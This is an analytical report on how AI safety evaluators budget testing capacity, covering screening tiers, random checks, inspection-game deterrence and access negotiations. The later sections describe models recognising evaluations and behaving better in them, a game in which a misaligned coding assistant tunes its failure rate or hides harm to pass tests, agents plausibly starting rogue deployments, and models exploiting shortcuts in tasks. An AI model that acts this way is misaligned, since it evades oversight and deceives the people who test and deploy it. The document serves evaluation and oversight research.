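Evaluators already weight risks by harm, though without a formula. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI regularly tests for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify for regular testing, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

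The list leaves out some serious risks because it includes only measurable ones. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological threats in a lower tier for research, along with a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards. This makes some sense under the expected-harm rule, because a test that can't find the problem doesn't prevent any harm. But if the harm is large, the rule also supports using capacity to develop a better test, and OpenAI says it will invest in one for each of these categories.

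OpenAI also gives biological tests priority over chemical ones because the potential harm is greater, and uses the biological results as indicators for both. This saves work but assumes that biological and chemical abilities rise together. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that scores can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one does not show that a model is weak in the others. If scores vary that much within one field, evidence is needed that biological results predict chemical ability.

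The institute chose its subjects for their potential harm, but also looked for areas where government has special expertise and where it would not duplicate other work. Both considerations fit the expected-harm rule. A week of testing prevents little harm if another evaluator would have found the same problem.

### Screening rules in use

The institute described three tiers of testing as its ideal end state. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. If these tests suggest a relevant rise in dangerous capabilities, staff spend another one to two weeks on manual elicitation, new attack strategies and some expert testing. A large jump or a worrying result at that stage leads to several weeks of full expert testing, which sometimes includes measuring how much the model helps human volunteers.

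This is the invented evaluator's screening plan with a stage added in the middle. The institute warned that its light tier had low accuracy, and it listed as an open question how often a light test would miss something a heavier one would find. If the invented screen missed half of the hazardous models instead of 20%, the evaluator would find fewer than 1.5 hazards, and 12 short studies would be slightly better even if the screen raised few false flags.

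OpenAI runs automated "Scalable Evaluations" on every model that its framework covers. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a preset score indicating that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can accept them or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. OpenAI says it chose this design because of the pace of releases. It also plans periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, which can show how much those tests miss.

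OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how the company meets its legal obligations, says that some screening evaluations help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that reaching the indicative score does not prove that it has. OpenAI also says that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. This removes the need to study every flagged model, but it also puts safeguards on some harmless ones.

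OpenAI's Astra model went through both stages in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, its highest level, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. By 1 September it had run more evaluations and placed Astra at that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The follow-up therefore took 25 days and confirmed the flag. One correct flag is not evidence about the models that the screen let through. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had begun to revise the framework by mid-August.

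Smaller developers can start with an even less demanding screen. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable, begins with preliminary evaluations that require few resources and a threshold for general capability. An evaluator could use the same rule to exclude a weak model from further testing after an afternoon's work, if general capability is a good guide to the hazard.

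### When a similar model needs less checking

Much of the saving in these rules comes from inferring that a model needs only a light check if it closely resembles one that a thorough check found acceptable. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures when it fine-tunes, compresses or distils (trains a smaller model to imitate) a model below its "High" threshold, unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

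*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two cases in which the comparison works. In the first, the new model is less capable in every area than a model that was safe without safeguards. In the second, the new model is about as capable as one that is safe because of particular safeguards, and the developer will apply those safeguards to the new model in a similar way. Developers may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest if the score comes close to a level of concern.

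A small sample of benchmark questions can be too imprecise to show whether a new model is better than an old one. If each model attempts a different random 100 questions and gets about half of them right, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 7 points. A new model that is actually 5 points better would then score below the old one about a quarter of the time. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the error.

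The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI's governance framework is partly meant to satisfy, uses the comparison to grant an exemption. Developers that sign the code must normally bring in independent external evaluators, but they don't have to for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already judged acceptable. The new model must not score meaningfully higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm and know of no change in its design, tools or safeguards that would raise the risk. A developer is also exempt if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one, so a shortage of evaluators directly reduces the amount of outside checking.

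The inference fails when a model gains one narrow skill while its general scores stay flat, or when it gains a new kind of input or tool. The Forum's example is a feature that helps with biological laboratory work, which could justify a thorough assessment even if the model scores below the frontier on general benchmarks. Similar capability is also weak evidence of similar conduct, because a change in training can make a model more willing to break rules without making it more capable.

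A rule that gives models less scrutiny when they resemble earlier ones might have given GPT-6.1 Astra too little. Its version number suggests a small step from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released. But according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company held GPT-6.1 Astra back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

If a full study of model A, the reference model, missed a hazard, every descendant that an evaluator clears by comparison with it may carry the same hazard. In the invented example, a model that passes a full study still has a 3% chance of being hazardous, and comparing ten close relatives with that model does not give the evaluator ten new chances to catch a missed hazard.

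Small increases also accumulate. In a series of ten models that each score 2% higher than the one before, the last scores about 20% higher than the first. An evaluator can limit this drift by comparing each new model with the last one that had a full study, and by ordering another full study after a set number of comparisons or when the total gain reaches a set limit.

### Assessing companies instead of models

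When developers release models every few weeks, even light checks of each release add up to a lot of work. Some assessors have responded by assessing developers rather than individual models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as "entity-based rather than model-specific". The four companies took part on agreed terms and gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically, regardless of what the companies had released in the meantime.

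METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones but could not make them highly robust. Testing a model alone could not have answered this, because the answer also depends on the company's security and monitoring. One study of a monitoring system is informative about every model it covers, including those the company never releases.

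Anthropic has moved in the same direction. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* worked model by model, and the company could release a model without stronger safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. The third version instead commits Anthropic to a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the redesign welcomes these reports and argues that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work.

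Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for the timing of the reports and for external review. According to Anthropic, a trust that oversees the company has also been able to request such a review since April 2026. Under the EU code, developers should update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and make evaluation periods long enough for the risk and the method.

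A fixed calendar makes the workload predictable. Assessing four companies twice a year takes eight assessments, whether the companies release ten models or forty. But a model finished just after an assessment must wait for the next one. With assessments every six months, the average wait is three months if models appear at random times. METR finished its first assessment in mid-March and tentatively planned the next for late 2026, so a model finished in April could have been in use inside a company for more than half a year before METR's next assessment.

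Training runs are a third possible unit. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR's two assessments inside OpenAI will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. One assessment of a run can inform the study of every model it produces, and evaluators can carry it out before anyone uses those models.

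Evaluators can test models on a regular schedule and do extra testing when certain events occur. The AI Security Institute suggested testing when a model passes the previous best scores during training, when a developer adds tools or allows fine-tuning, and when outsiders discover a new way to improve existing models' capabilities. Such a discovery can make a model more dangerous without a new release, so a scheme tied to releases would miss it.

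### Keeping part of the capacity random

Triage relies heavily on information from the developer, which gives the developer a way to steer it. OpenAI decides which deployments its framework covers, and its own advisory group settles unclear cases. It brings in outside evaluators if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outside assessors who repeat a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. These priorities are sensible if the developer tests and reports honestly. But a developer that wanted to avoid attention could report a false score well below the threshold, or get a low score by running the test with weak elicitation.

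An evaluator can reserve part of its capacity for models it picks at random from a list of all the developer's models, after the developer has submitted its results. The developer then can't reduce any model's chance of being checked to zero. Random checks may also deter misreporting. Because the evaluator knows each model's chance of selection, it can estimate how many hazards its normal triage misses.

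If the invented evaluator sets aside five of its 60 weeks for a short study of one randomly chosen unflagged model, the average number of hazards it finds with the better screen falls moderately, from about 2.1 to 1.9. In return, each unflagged model has about a one-in-nine chance of selection.

However, one random study a year is a weak check on the screen. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 10% of unflagged models are hazardous takes about 30 studies that find no hazard, if the studies detect every hazardous model they examine, or about 60 if they detect only half. Several evaluators would have to pool their random studies to reach these numbers within a few years.

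Random selection takes much less capacity when it is applied to individual results. Suppose a developer reports 40 test results, of which ten are wrong. An evaluator that reruns four at random has about a 70% chance of picking at least one wrong result. It can still rerun every result near a threshold, where a small error could change the decision. The Forum notes that models give varying answers and that an exact repeat is often difficult, so a small difference between two runs is not evidence of misreporting. The evaluator needs to decide in advance how large a difference it will investigate.

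The random share should be larger when the evaluator has less reason to trust the developer's information. If the evaluator runs the screen itself, with free access to the model, the developer has fewer ways to influence the result. The evaluator still needs a complete list of models to sample from, and models that the developer uses only internally are the easiest to leave off.

### Sharing results

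Evaluators can gain capacity without hiring anyone if they avoid repeating each other's work. Suppose two evaluators each have 60 weeks and each choose four models at random from the same 12 for full studies. If they choose separately, they will both study the same 1.3 models on average and together find about 1.5 hazards. If they agree to study eight different models, they will find 1.8 on average.

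Sharing screening results also helps. If another body has already screened all 12 models, the hypothetical evaluator saves 12 weeks and can carry out four full studies instead of 3.2. When the screen flags a third of harmless models, the extra studies raise the average number of hazards found from 1.3 to 1.6.

OpenAI's four outside assessors, introduced in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, divide the work by subject. According to ITPro, Apollo Research looks for signs that models could covertly work against their developers, Goodfire analyses models during training, METR examines alignment and monitoring, and Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. This division limits duplication, but if one group makes a mistake, the others may be unable to notice it.

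An evaluator can rely on someone else's result only if it knows how they got it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists what a report should include: the claim being tested, the tasks, the exact system with its tools and safeguards, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for invalid results. These details can change a conclusion. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting successes in which the model had exploited shortcuts.

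Common tools make results easier to combine. The AI Security Institute has publicly released Inspect, its evaluation software, and METR now runs its time-horizon tests on it. When METR switched to Inspect, it retested models to keep its estimates comparable. OpenAI asks evaluators to include at least one baseline run of its models through Codex, its coding agent, which gives different groups a shared starting point. However, the Forum says a lack of technical standards still makes results from different assessors hard to compare.

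Results for each task and attempt are more useful to share than a single score. Another evaluator can use them to look for invalid successes, estimate task difficulty and choose a shorter test for the next model. The tasks are riskier to share, because a model that has seen the answers in training will score too well. Evaluators may also need to avoid publishing dangerous details. They can publish scores and methods while sharing the tasks and logs only with evaluators that have suitable security.

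Some repetition is worthwhile. If one study has a 10% chance of missing a hazard, a second full, independent study would cut that chance to 1%. The gain may be much smaller if both groups use the same tasks, software and elicitation methods, because they will tend to miss the same things. An evaluator that receives a shared result can learn more from repeating the work if it uses its own methods and randomly selects some of the results it repeats.

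## When developers or models can anticipate the check

The calculations so far assume that hazards do not depend on what evaluators check. But a developer that can guess what an evaluator will check may break its promises where the evaluator is unlikely to notice. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than in ordinary use.

### When compliance pays

Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model without certain safeguards, and skipping them would bring it a gain of g, for example through earlier sales. An evaluator checks the release with probability p, and a check exposes the breach with probability s. If that happens, the developer gets no gain and suffers a loss of F. The expected value of the breach is:

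(1 − ps)g − psF

Complying brings no gain and no loss, so it is at least as good as the breach when:

ps ≥ g / (g + F)

The product ps is the chance that the evaluator catches a given breach. If the hypothetical evaluator fully studies four of its 12 models at random, p is one third. If the studies' sensitivity, s, is 90%, ps is 30%, and the developer has a reason to comply only if F is at least 2.3 times g. If s is only 45%, F must be at least 5.7 times g. The table applies the same formula to the other ways of spending 60 evaluator-weeks.

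| Plan | Chance of catching a given breach | Smallest F that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Full studies of four random models, 90% sensitivity | 30% | 2.3g |
| Full studies of four random models, 45% sensitivity | 15% | 5.7g |
| Five weeks on each of 12 models | 50% | 1.0g |
| Screen with 10% false flags, then full studies | 70% | 0.4g |
| Screen with 33% false flags, then full studies | 43% | 1.3g |

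These figures assume that a study exposes a deliberate breach as easily as an accidental hazard. A developer hiding a breach will try to lower s. Plans with a screen are the easiest to defeat because the developer may learn which warning signs trigger the screen.

Deterrence can also fail suddenly. Suppose F is three times g, which is enough when the evaluator does four full studies. If the evaluator loses a quarter of its staff and can do only three, ps falls to 22.5% and F would have to be 3.4 times g to deter developers. The evaluator's ability to find existing hazards has fallen by only a quarter, but every developer that reasons this way now has a motive to break its promise.

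### Why higher penalties can reduce checking

The evaluator also responds to what it expects developers to do. If all developers comply, checks find nothing and the evaluator would rather spend its time elsewhere. If it stops checking, developers benefit from breaking their promises, and once they do, checks become worthwhile again. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so in equilibrium both sides use mixed strategies, choosing at random with particular probabilities.

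The evaluator checks just often enough that the developer gains nothing by switching between compliance and breach. The developer breaks its promise just often enough to make a check worth its cost:

Probability of a check = g / (s(g + F))

Probability of a breach = c / (sB)

Here c is the cost of a check, and B is how much the evaluator values catching a breach instead of letting it through. The penalty F appears only in the formula for checks, while c and B appear only in the formula for breaches.

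For example, suppose a study takes 15 weeks and the evaluator values catching a breach at 100 weeks of work. With a sensitivity of 90%, developers commit a breach 17% of the time. If the penalty F is five times g, the evaluator checks 19% of models, or about two of the 12. If F rises to ten times g, the evaluator checks only 10% of models, but developers still commit a breach 17% of the time.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds the same effect in a game between a solver model, which answers questions, and an auditor model, which decides whether to inspect the answers. In equilibrium, a heavier penalty for bad answers reduces inspection and leaves the share of good answers unchanged. Because the two models change gradually during training, they may never settle at the equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues added a controller that keeps adjusting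 both models' rewards. In programming tests with a small model, this reduced hallucinations by as much as 52%. The experiment tested how models respond to training, so it is only weak evidence about how companies would respond to an evaluator.

The effect depends on the evaluator being free to check less often. If a law or contract fixes the number of checks, a higher penalty makes breaches less attractive. Illinois, for example, fixes the frequency of one kind of check by requiring annual audits. An evaluator that can choose how often to check needs a stronger incentive to do so. In the example, doubling B halves the breach rate to about 8%.

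### Random timing

The probability p deters only if the developer can't tell when a check is coming. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulated a firm that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds to an auditor who checks four of them. A firm that knew the dates told the truth in those four rounds and overstated its figure by 5 percentage points in the other eight. The auditor never caught it, even when the dates had been drawn at random.

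In all 30 simulated runs, an auditor that kept its randomly drawn audit dates secret caught a firm that lied in every round, after 1.3 rounds on average. It also always caught a firm that guessed the dates and told the truth only on those, after 2.1 rounds on average. A random schedule therefore helps only if the developer does not see it in advance.

A firm can also exploit the rule for judging a report. The auditor in the simulation allows for random noise, so it accepts an error of about 3 points when a report rests on 1,000 records and about 10 points when it rests on 100. A firm that used only 100 records could overstate its figure by 5 points in every round and pass every audit. A minimum sample size exposed this at the first audit, but would also have flagged an honest firm that had few records. A developer could use the same trick by reporting a benchmark score from only a few tasks.

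The simulation includes no gains or penalties, and Burnat and Davidson did not fit it to the behaviour of real firms. It shows what a schedule or rule would let a dishonest firm do, but not how many firms would do it.

AI developers can easily predict many checks. They know when a pre-release test is coming, and assessments on a fixed calendar give them months to prepare. Surprise visits would require permanent access to the company. An evaluator without that access could come on a fixed date but pick at random which weeks of the past year's logs to examine. The developer can't change how it behaved in those weeks, but it might alter the logs, so the evaluator also needs records that show any tampering.

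### What a developer loses under voluntary arrangements

F is hard to estimate when developers submit to checks voluntarily. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) is a useful starting point because it separates two consequences of failing an audit. It models audits of "machine unlearning", in which a company removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. A company that fails pays a fine and must then remove that influence after all, which makes its model less useful.

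A voluntary arrangement may have no fine. Having to fix the model mostly removes the gain from the breach, so it adds little to F. The rest of F has to come from delays, lost customers, bad publicity or a regulator's attention. Most of these consequences follow only if someone outside the company learns of the finding.

Suppose a developer would lose ten times g from a public finding, but only one finding in five becomes public. The expected loss from a finding, F, is then twice g, which is too small to deter breaches when the evaluator does four full studies at 90% sensitivity. If findings always stay confidential, F may be close to zero, and the evaluator would have to catch nearly every breach to deter any.

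Evaluators also have less reason to check when access is voluntary, because an evaluator that reports a serious breach may lose access to future models. This lowers B, the evaluator's benefit from catching a breach. If B falls from 100 weeks to 50 in the earlier example, the equilibrium breach rate doubles to 33%.

Voluntary checks are still useful, because many failures are accidents that the developer would like to know about and has no reason to hide. They are therefore better at finding honest mistakes than at deterring deliberate breaches.

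### The capacity trap

The inspection game assumes that the developer knows how likely a check is. A developer that doesn't know may try to estimate this from how often evaluators have checked it before. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) shows how a long run without audits can lead a firm to violate the rules even when its inspector is trying as hard as possible.

In this model, the firm does not know which of two types of inspector it faces. A constrained inspector completes audits at a low, fixed rate. A functioning inspector completes them more often and can raise its rate through effort, but still fails to complete some. The inspector, in turn, does not know whether the firm always complies or violates when it benefits from doing so. In each period, both sides see whether an audit took place.

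In one of Lukyanov's numerical examples, the constrained inspector has a 2% chance of completing an audit in each period. The functioning inspector has a 20% chance with low effort and 80% with high effort. An audit detects a violation 90% of the time, and F is four times g. The inspection game formula implies that a firm that thinks only about the current period will violate if it puts the chance of an audit below 22%.

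The firm initially considers the two types equally likely. If it assumes that a functioning inspector would make a high effort, it puts the probability of an audit at 41%, the average of 2% and 80%, and complies. Then a period passes without an audit. This happens 98% of the time with a constrained inspector but only 20% of the time with a functioning one, so the odds that the inspector is constrained rise by a factor of 4.9. The table continues the calculation.

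| Missed audits in a row | Firm's belief that the inspector is constrained | Audit probability the firm expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 41% |
| 1 | 83% | 15% |
| 2 | 96% | 5% |
| 3 | 99% | 3% |

After one missed audit, the expected probability is below 22%, so the firm violates. If the firm instead assumed that a functioning inspector had been making little effort, it would learn less from each missed audit, and the probability would fall below 22% only after six.

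The violation gives a functioning inspector a strong reason to make a high effort, because there is now something to find. But the firm sees only whether audits happen, not the inspector's effort, and each missed audit makes it more confident that the inspector is constrained. In this situation, called the capacity trap, a functioning inspector still has an 80% chance of completing an audit in every period, while the firm believes the chance of an audit is close to 2%.

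A firm that cares about the future is more cautious, because in this model a detected violation ends the relationship and any later gains. If the firm values each period 90% as much as the one before, the formulas imply that 12 missed audits in a row are enough to make it violate, even if it learns as slowly as the model allows. Lukyanov's guarantee that a functioning inspector would also be making its highest effort requires 575 missed audits in a row for this firm, and 9,892 for one that values each period 99% as much as the one before. The trap may begin much sooner, but the theorem does not show that it is likely to happen.

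A completed audit can make the firm expect more audits even if it finds nothing. In the example, if one audit followed two missed ones and the firm still assumed high effort, its belief that the inspector is constrained would fall from 96% to 38%, and the expected audit probability would rise from 5% to 51%.

Lukyanov also compares inspection systems with the same average audit rate. A system with a higher minimum rate and a lower maximum rate keeps the firm's expectation of an audit higher after a period of silence. Under some further conditions it also reduces expected harm, though by only 0.2% over two periods in one worked example. For AI evaluators, this supports reserving some staff for a few guaranteed checks. The model assumes that every audit has the same sensitivity, so it does not justify replacing thorough checks with superficial ones.

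A long record without a violation can also mislead outsiders. Firms that always comply stay in business, but so do dishonest firms whose inspectors rarely complete an audit. Someone who knows only that a developer has never failed an audit can't tell which kind it is and should also ask how many audits inspectors completed.

The model only partly fits AI evaluation. Developers can usually see whether an audit took place because evaluators need them to grant access, although METR can test public models without special access. A shortage of experts can also limit an evaluator for years, which is close to the model's assumption that capacity never changes. But evaluators do grow, and developers can read about their budgets and staff numbers instead of inferring capacity only from the absence of audits. Developers are less likely to know how much of that capacity an evaluator will use on them.

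The assumption that a finding ends the relationship fits AI testing poorly, because a developer that fails a test will usually fix the AI model and carry on. Lukyanov notes that routine penalties would need a different theoretical model. The theorem also requires a functioning inspector to complete more audits than a constrained one, even when the functioning inspector makes little effort. A large institute that is busy with other companies might not meet that condition.

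When audits are voluntary, an audit may be missing only because the developer refused access, which reveals nothing about the evaluator's capacity. The capacity trap is therefore a bigger concern for a regulator with a legal right to inspect than for a nonprofit that can audit only when invited.

### Tests that a model can recognise

The rule of three applies only if a model behaves in tests as it would in ordinary use, and evaluation awareness can break this condition. If a model recognises every test and behaves well whenever it recognises one, a million clean results provide no more information about its behaviour in use than a thousand.

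Partial recognition also weakens the evidence. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of them, but behaves in the rest as it would in ordinary use. Then 1,000 clean results provide only as much evidence as 100 clean results from unrecognised tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. The evaluator can't calculate this correction from clean results alone, because they don't show how many tests the model recognised.

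A model can behave differently when tested without being conscious or having human-like intentions. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced pollution. It also describes an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to eliminate those that replicated quickly by checking replication rates in test episodes. The surviving organisms replicated slowly in those episodes and quickly everywhere else. Training that rewards good behaviour only in recognisable tests could have a similar effect on an AI model.

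*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report that accompanies the model, states that "verbalized evaluation awareness", in which the model mentions that it may be in a test, is significantly higher than in earlier models.

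How often a model says it is being tested may understate how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. A model that mentions a test also does not necessarily behave differently in it. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, the evaluator needs to compare the model's behaviour in tests it recognises with its behaviour in similar situations it takes for real use.

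### The evaluation game

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out what a series of clean tests would show about a model that adapts to them. In their example, a company runs an AI coding assistant through 1,000 tests and releases it only if all the code is secure. Users then give it 10,000 tasks. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it prefers to write insecure code after release.

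A clean test result is less reassuring if a misaligned assistant can choose its failure rate to suit the test. Under the simpler assumption that the assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, both in tests and in use, it would have only a 0.004% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so a clean result would be very reassuring.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing all tests | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned | Average insecure results in 10,000 uses |
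|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 1% of the time everywhere | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Cannot tell tests from use | 37% | 27% | 10 |

A misaligned assistant that recognises every test writes secure code in all of them and insecure code after deployment. Its test results are identical to an honest assistant's, so the company's estimate stays at 50%. The tests can still show that the assistant can write secure code, but not that it will do so after deployment.

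An assistant that can't tell tests from use has to choose one failure rate for both. A higher rate lets it do more harm if the company releases it, but also makes release less likely. If it gains nothing from being released and then behaving well, its best choice is to write insecure code in about one of every 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests and, if released, would write insecure code about ten times in 10,000 uses.

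More tests would not raise the company's chance of catching this assistant. With 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, its best failure rate falls to about one in 10,000, and it still has a 37% chance of passing. But the average number of insecure results falls from ten to one, so testing limits the harm even when the assistant passes. The harm still grows with use. If the assistant passed a million tests, it would fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

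The 37% also depends on the assistant's preferences. With 1,000 tests, if the assistant valued each secure result in use more than about a thousandth as much as an insecure one, its best choice would be never to produce an insecure result. If it would rather not be released than behave well, it takes more risks, so the tests are more likely to catch it.

Real assistants may fall between these cases, where some situations reveal whether they are tests. Kovařík and colleagues find that whether more tests help depends on where the clues appear. If real use often contains signs that no test has, the assistant can behave perfectly until it sees one, so adding more tests does not help. If only tests contain signs, their absence suggests real use, so the assistant misbehaves whenever it sees none. Tests without signs can then catch it, and running more of them may help. Evaluators therefore need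 to look for features of real use that their tests lack, as well as unrealistic features in the tests.

Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that can do harm in ways the company can't detect. A misaligned assistant would prefer this to behaving well, and its results would look clean however many tests the company ran. A scorer with zero sensitivity to one kind of failure has the same problem, but here the assistant seeks out the failures that the tests miss.

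Kovařík and colleagues describe these games as basic illustrations and warn against applying the results directly to real systems. The misaligned assistant in the games calculates its best strategy perfectly, whereas current models may be inconsistent and make mistakes that tests would catch. Some critics think that evaluators should wait for more evidence of scheming, or that tools for examining a model's internal workings will reveal it. Kovařík and colleagues reply that evaluators might not notice scheming when it first occurs, and that a model could adapt to the tools. Although the game does not show how many models would cheat, it does show that an evaluator who assumes a fixed failure rate could be far too confident after 1,000 clean results.

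### Sampling from real use

The most direct response is to sample from real use, or from something very close to it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply, and had a new model write a replacement. An AI judge then checked the replacement for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the rest of each conversation is real, it should contain few signs of a test. The new model showed evaluation awareness about as often as in ordinary use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

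Their data covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They fixed their forecasts for the GPT-5.4 release before looking at the results. In 13 cases, the frequency of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to fail predicted it correctly in 7.

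The simulation was less accurate for exact rates. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a fault called "calculator hacking" (1.7 cases predicted per 100,000 replies, against an actual 35.2). Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. They did better for types whose rates changed substantially, which a developer most needs to know.

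Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, such as tools that behaved differently. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that old conversations are a good substitute for new ones, at least between similar chatbots. Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that change over time.

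The method therefore restores much of what random sampling needs, but only for the kinds of use in the sample. For privacy reasons, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through OpenAI's programming interface or its coding agent, Codex. Someone planning serious misuse might well choose one of these excluded kinds of use.

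Privacy also makes it harder for outside evaluators to repeat the work, since a developer may be unable or unwilling to share its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The forecasts were less accurate but still informative, so outside evaluators could use the method without private data.

The evaluator can avoid simulation altogether by sampling a model's actual conversations after release. The model's behaviour in the sample is then its behaviour in use, whether or not it can recognise a test. But the failures in the sample have already happened, and so have many others that the evaluator did not draw. If the evaluator reviews a random fraction f of conversations and recognises a failure with probability s, the average number of failures up to and including the first one it catches is:

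1 / (f × s)

Suppose a model has 10 million conversations a day and fails in one of every 100,000. An evaluator reviews 1,000 conversations a day and recognises 80% of the failures it sees. On average, the evaluator will catch its first failure after 125 days, by which time the model will have failed 12,500 times.

A limited release reduces the harm without requiring more reviewers. If the developer initially allows only 10,000 conversations a day, the same reviewers can read a tenth of them, and the average number of failures before the first catch falls to 12.5. The first catch still takes 125 days on average, because failures are rarer when fewer people use the model. That delay would be a serious drawback for a developer in a hurry to release its model.

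An automated scorer that read every conversation would almost immediately catch most of the failures it could recognise, but it would be more intrusive than reading a sample. For minor faults, a developer may accept a few failures before someone notices. If a single failure could help someone make a pathogen, the evaluator has to test for it before release, and the model may recognise the tests.

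## Verification on negotiated terms

Random samples, secret audit dates and reviews of real conversations all require access that only the developer can give, and an evaluator usually has to agree on terms before getting it. The terms determine what the evaluator can see and how much of its work the public can read, so even a careful study may give outsiders little to rely on.

Evaluators can avoid negotiating only when a model's weights are public. METR lists 22 assessments since 2023 and marks 19 as partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. Evaluators can't learn from a downloaded model how its developer trained it, what more capable models the company uses internally, or whether anyone monitors those models.

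### What the parties negotiate

The parties to an agreement first set its scope, which might be as narrow as a single model about to go on sale or as broad as every model the company uses internally, the training runs that produced them, and the checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). They also agree on a period. METR's study of four companies in early 2026 had a four-week window, its study of Anthropic later that year took 11 weeks, and Apollo Research has four months at OpenAI.

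The evaluator also needs access to documents and to staff, who can explain a confusing result or mention a problem that nobody recorded. The agreement therefore has to specify which files the evaluator can open, which employees it can interview and on what subjects, and whether the company must be told about each conversation.

METR takes no money from developers and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does use free tokens from developers, which are a form of payment in kind. Without them, it would have to pay for its runs or do fewer. A reader's comment on Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* compares AI evaluators to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. The commenter thinks the firm kept quiet about Enron's fraud because it could not afford to lose such a large client.

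The company and the evaluator also negotiate publication. The company might have the right to approve the whole report, to redact parts of it, or only to read it in advance. A right to redact can cover the evaluator's conclusions or just the evidence behind them.

These arrangements used to be much looser. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots without formal commitments on access. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, with outside teams using their own methods. The larger agreements of 2026 add access to internal records and staff, which is harder to provide than access to a model.

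### METR's report on four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR private information and access to internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), for METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* on the risk of rogue deployments. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve, though some of METR's earlier agreements had required approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

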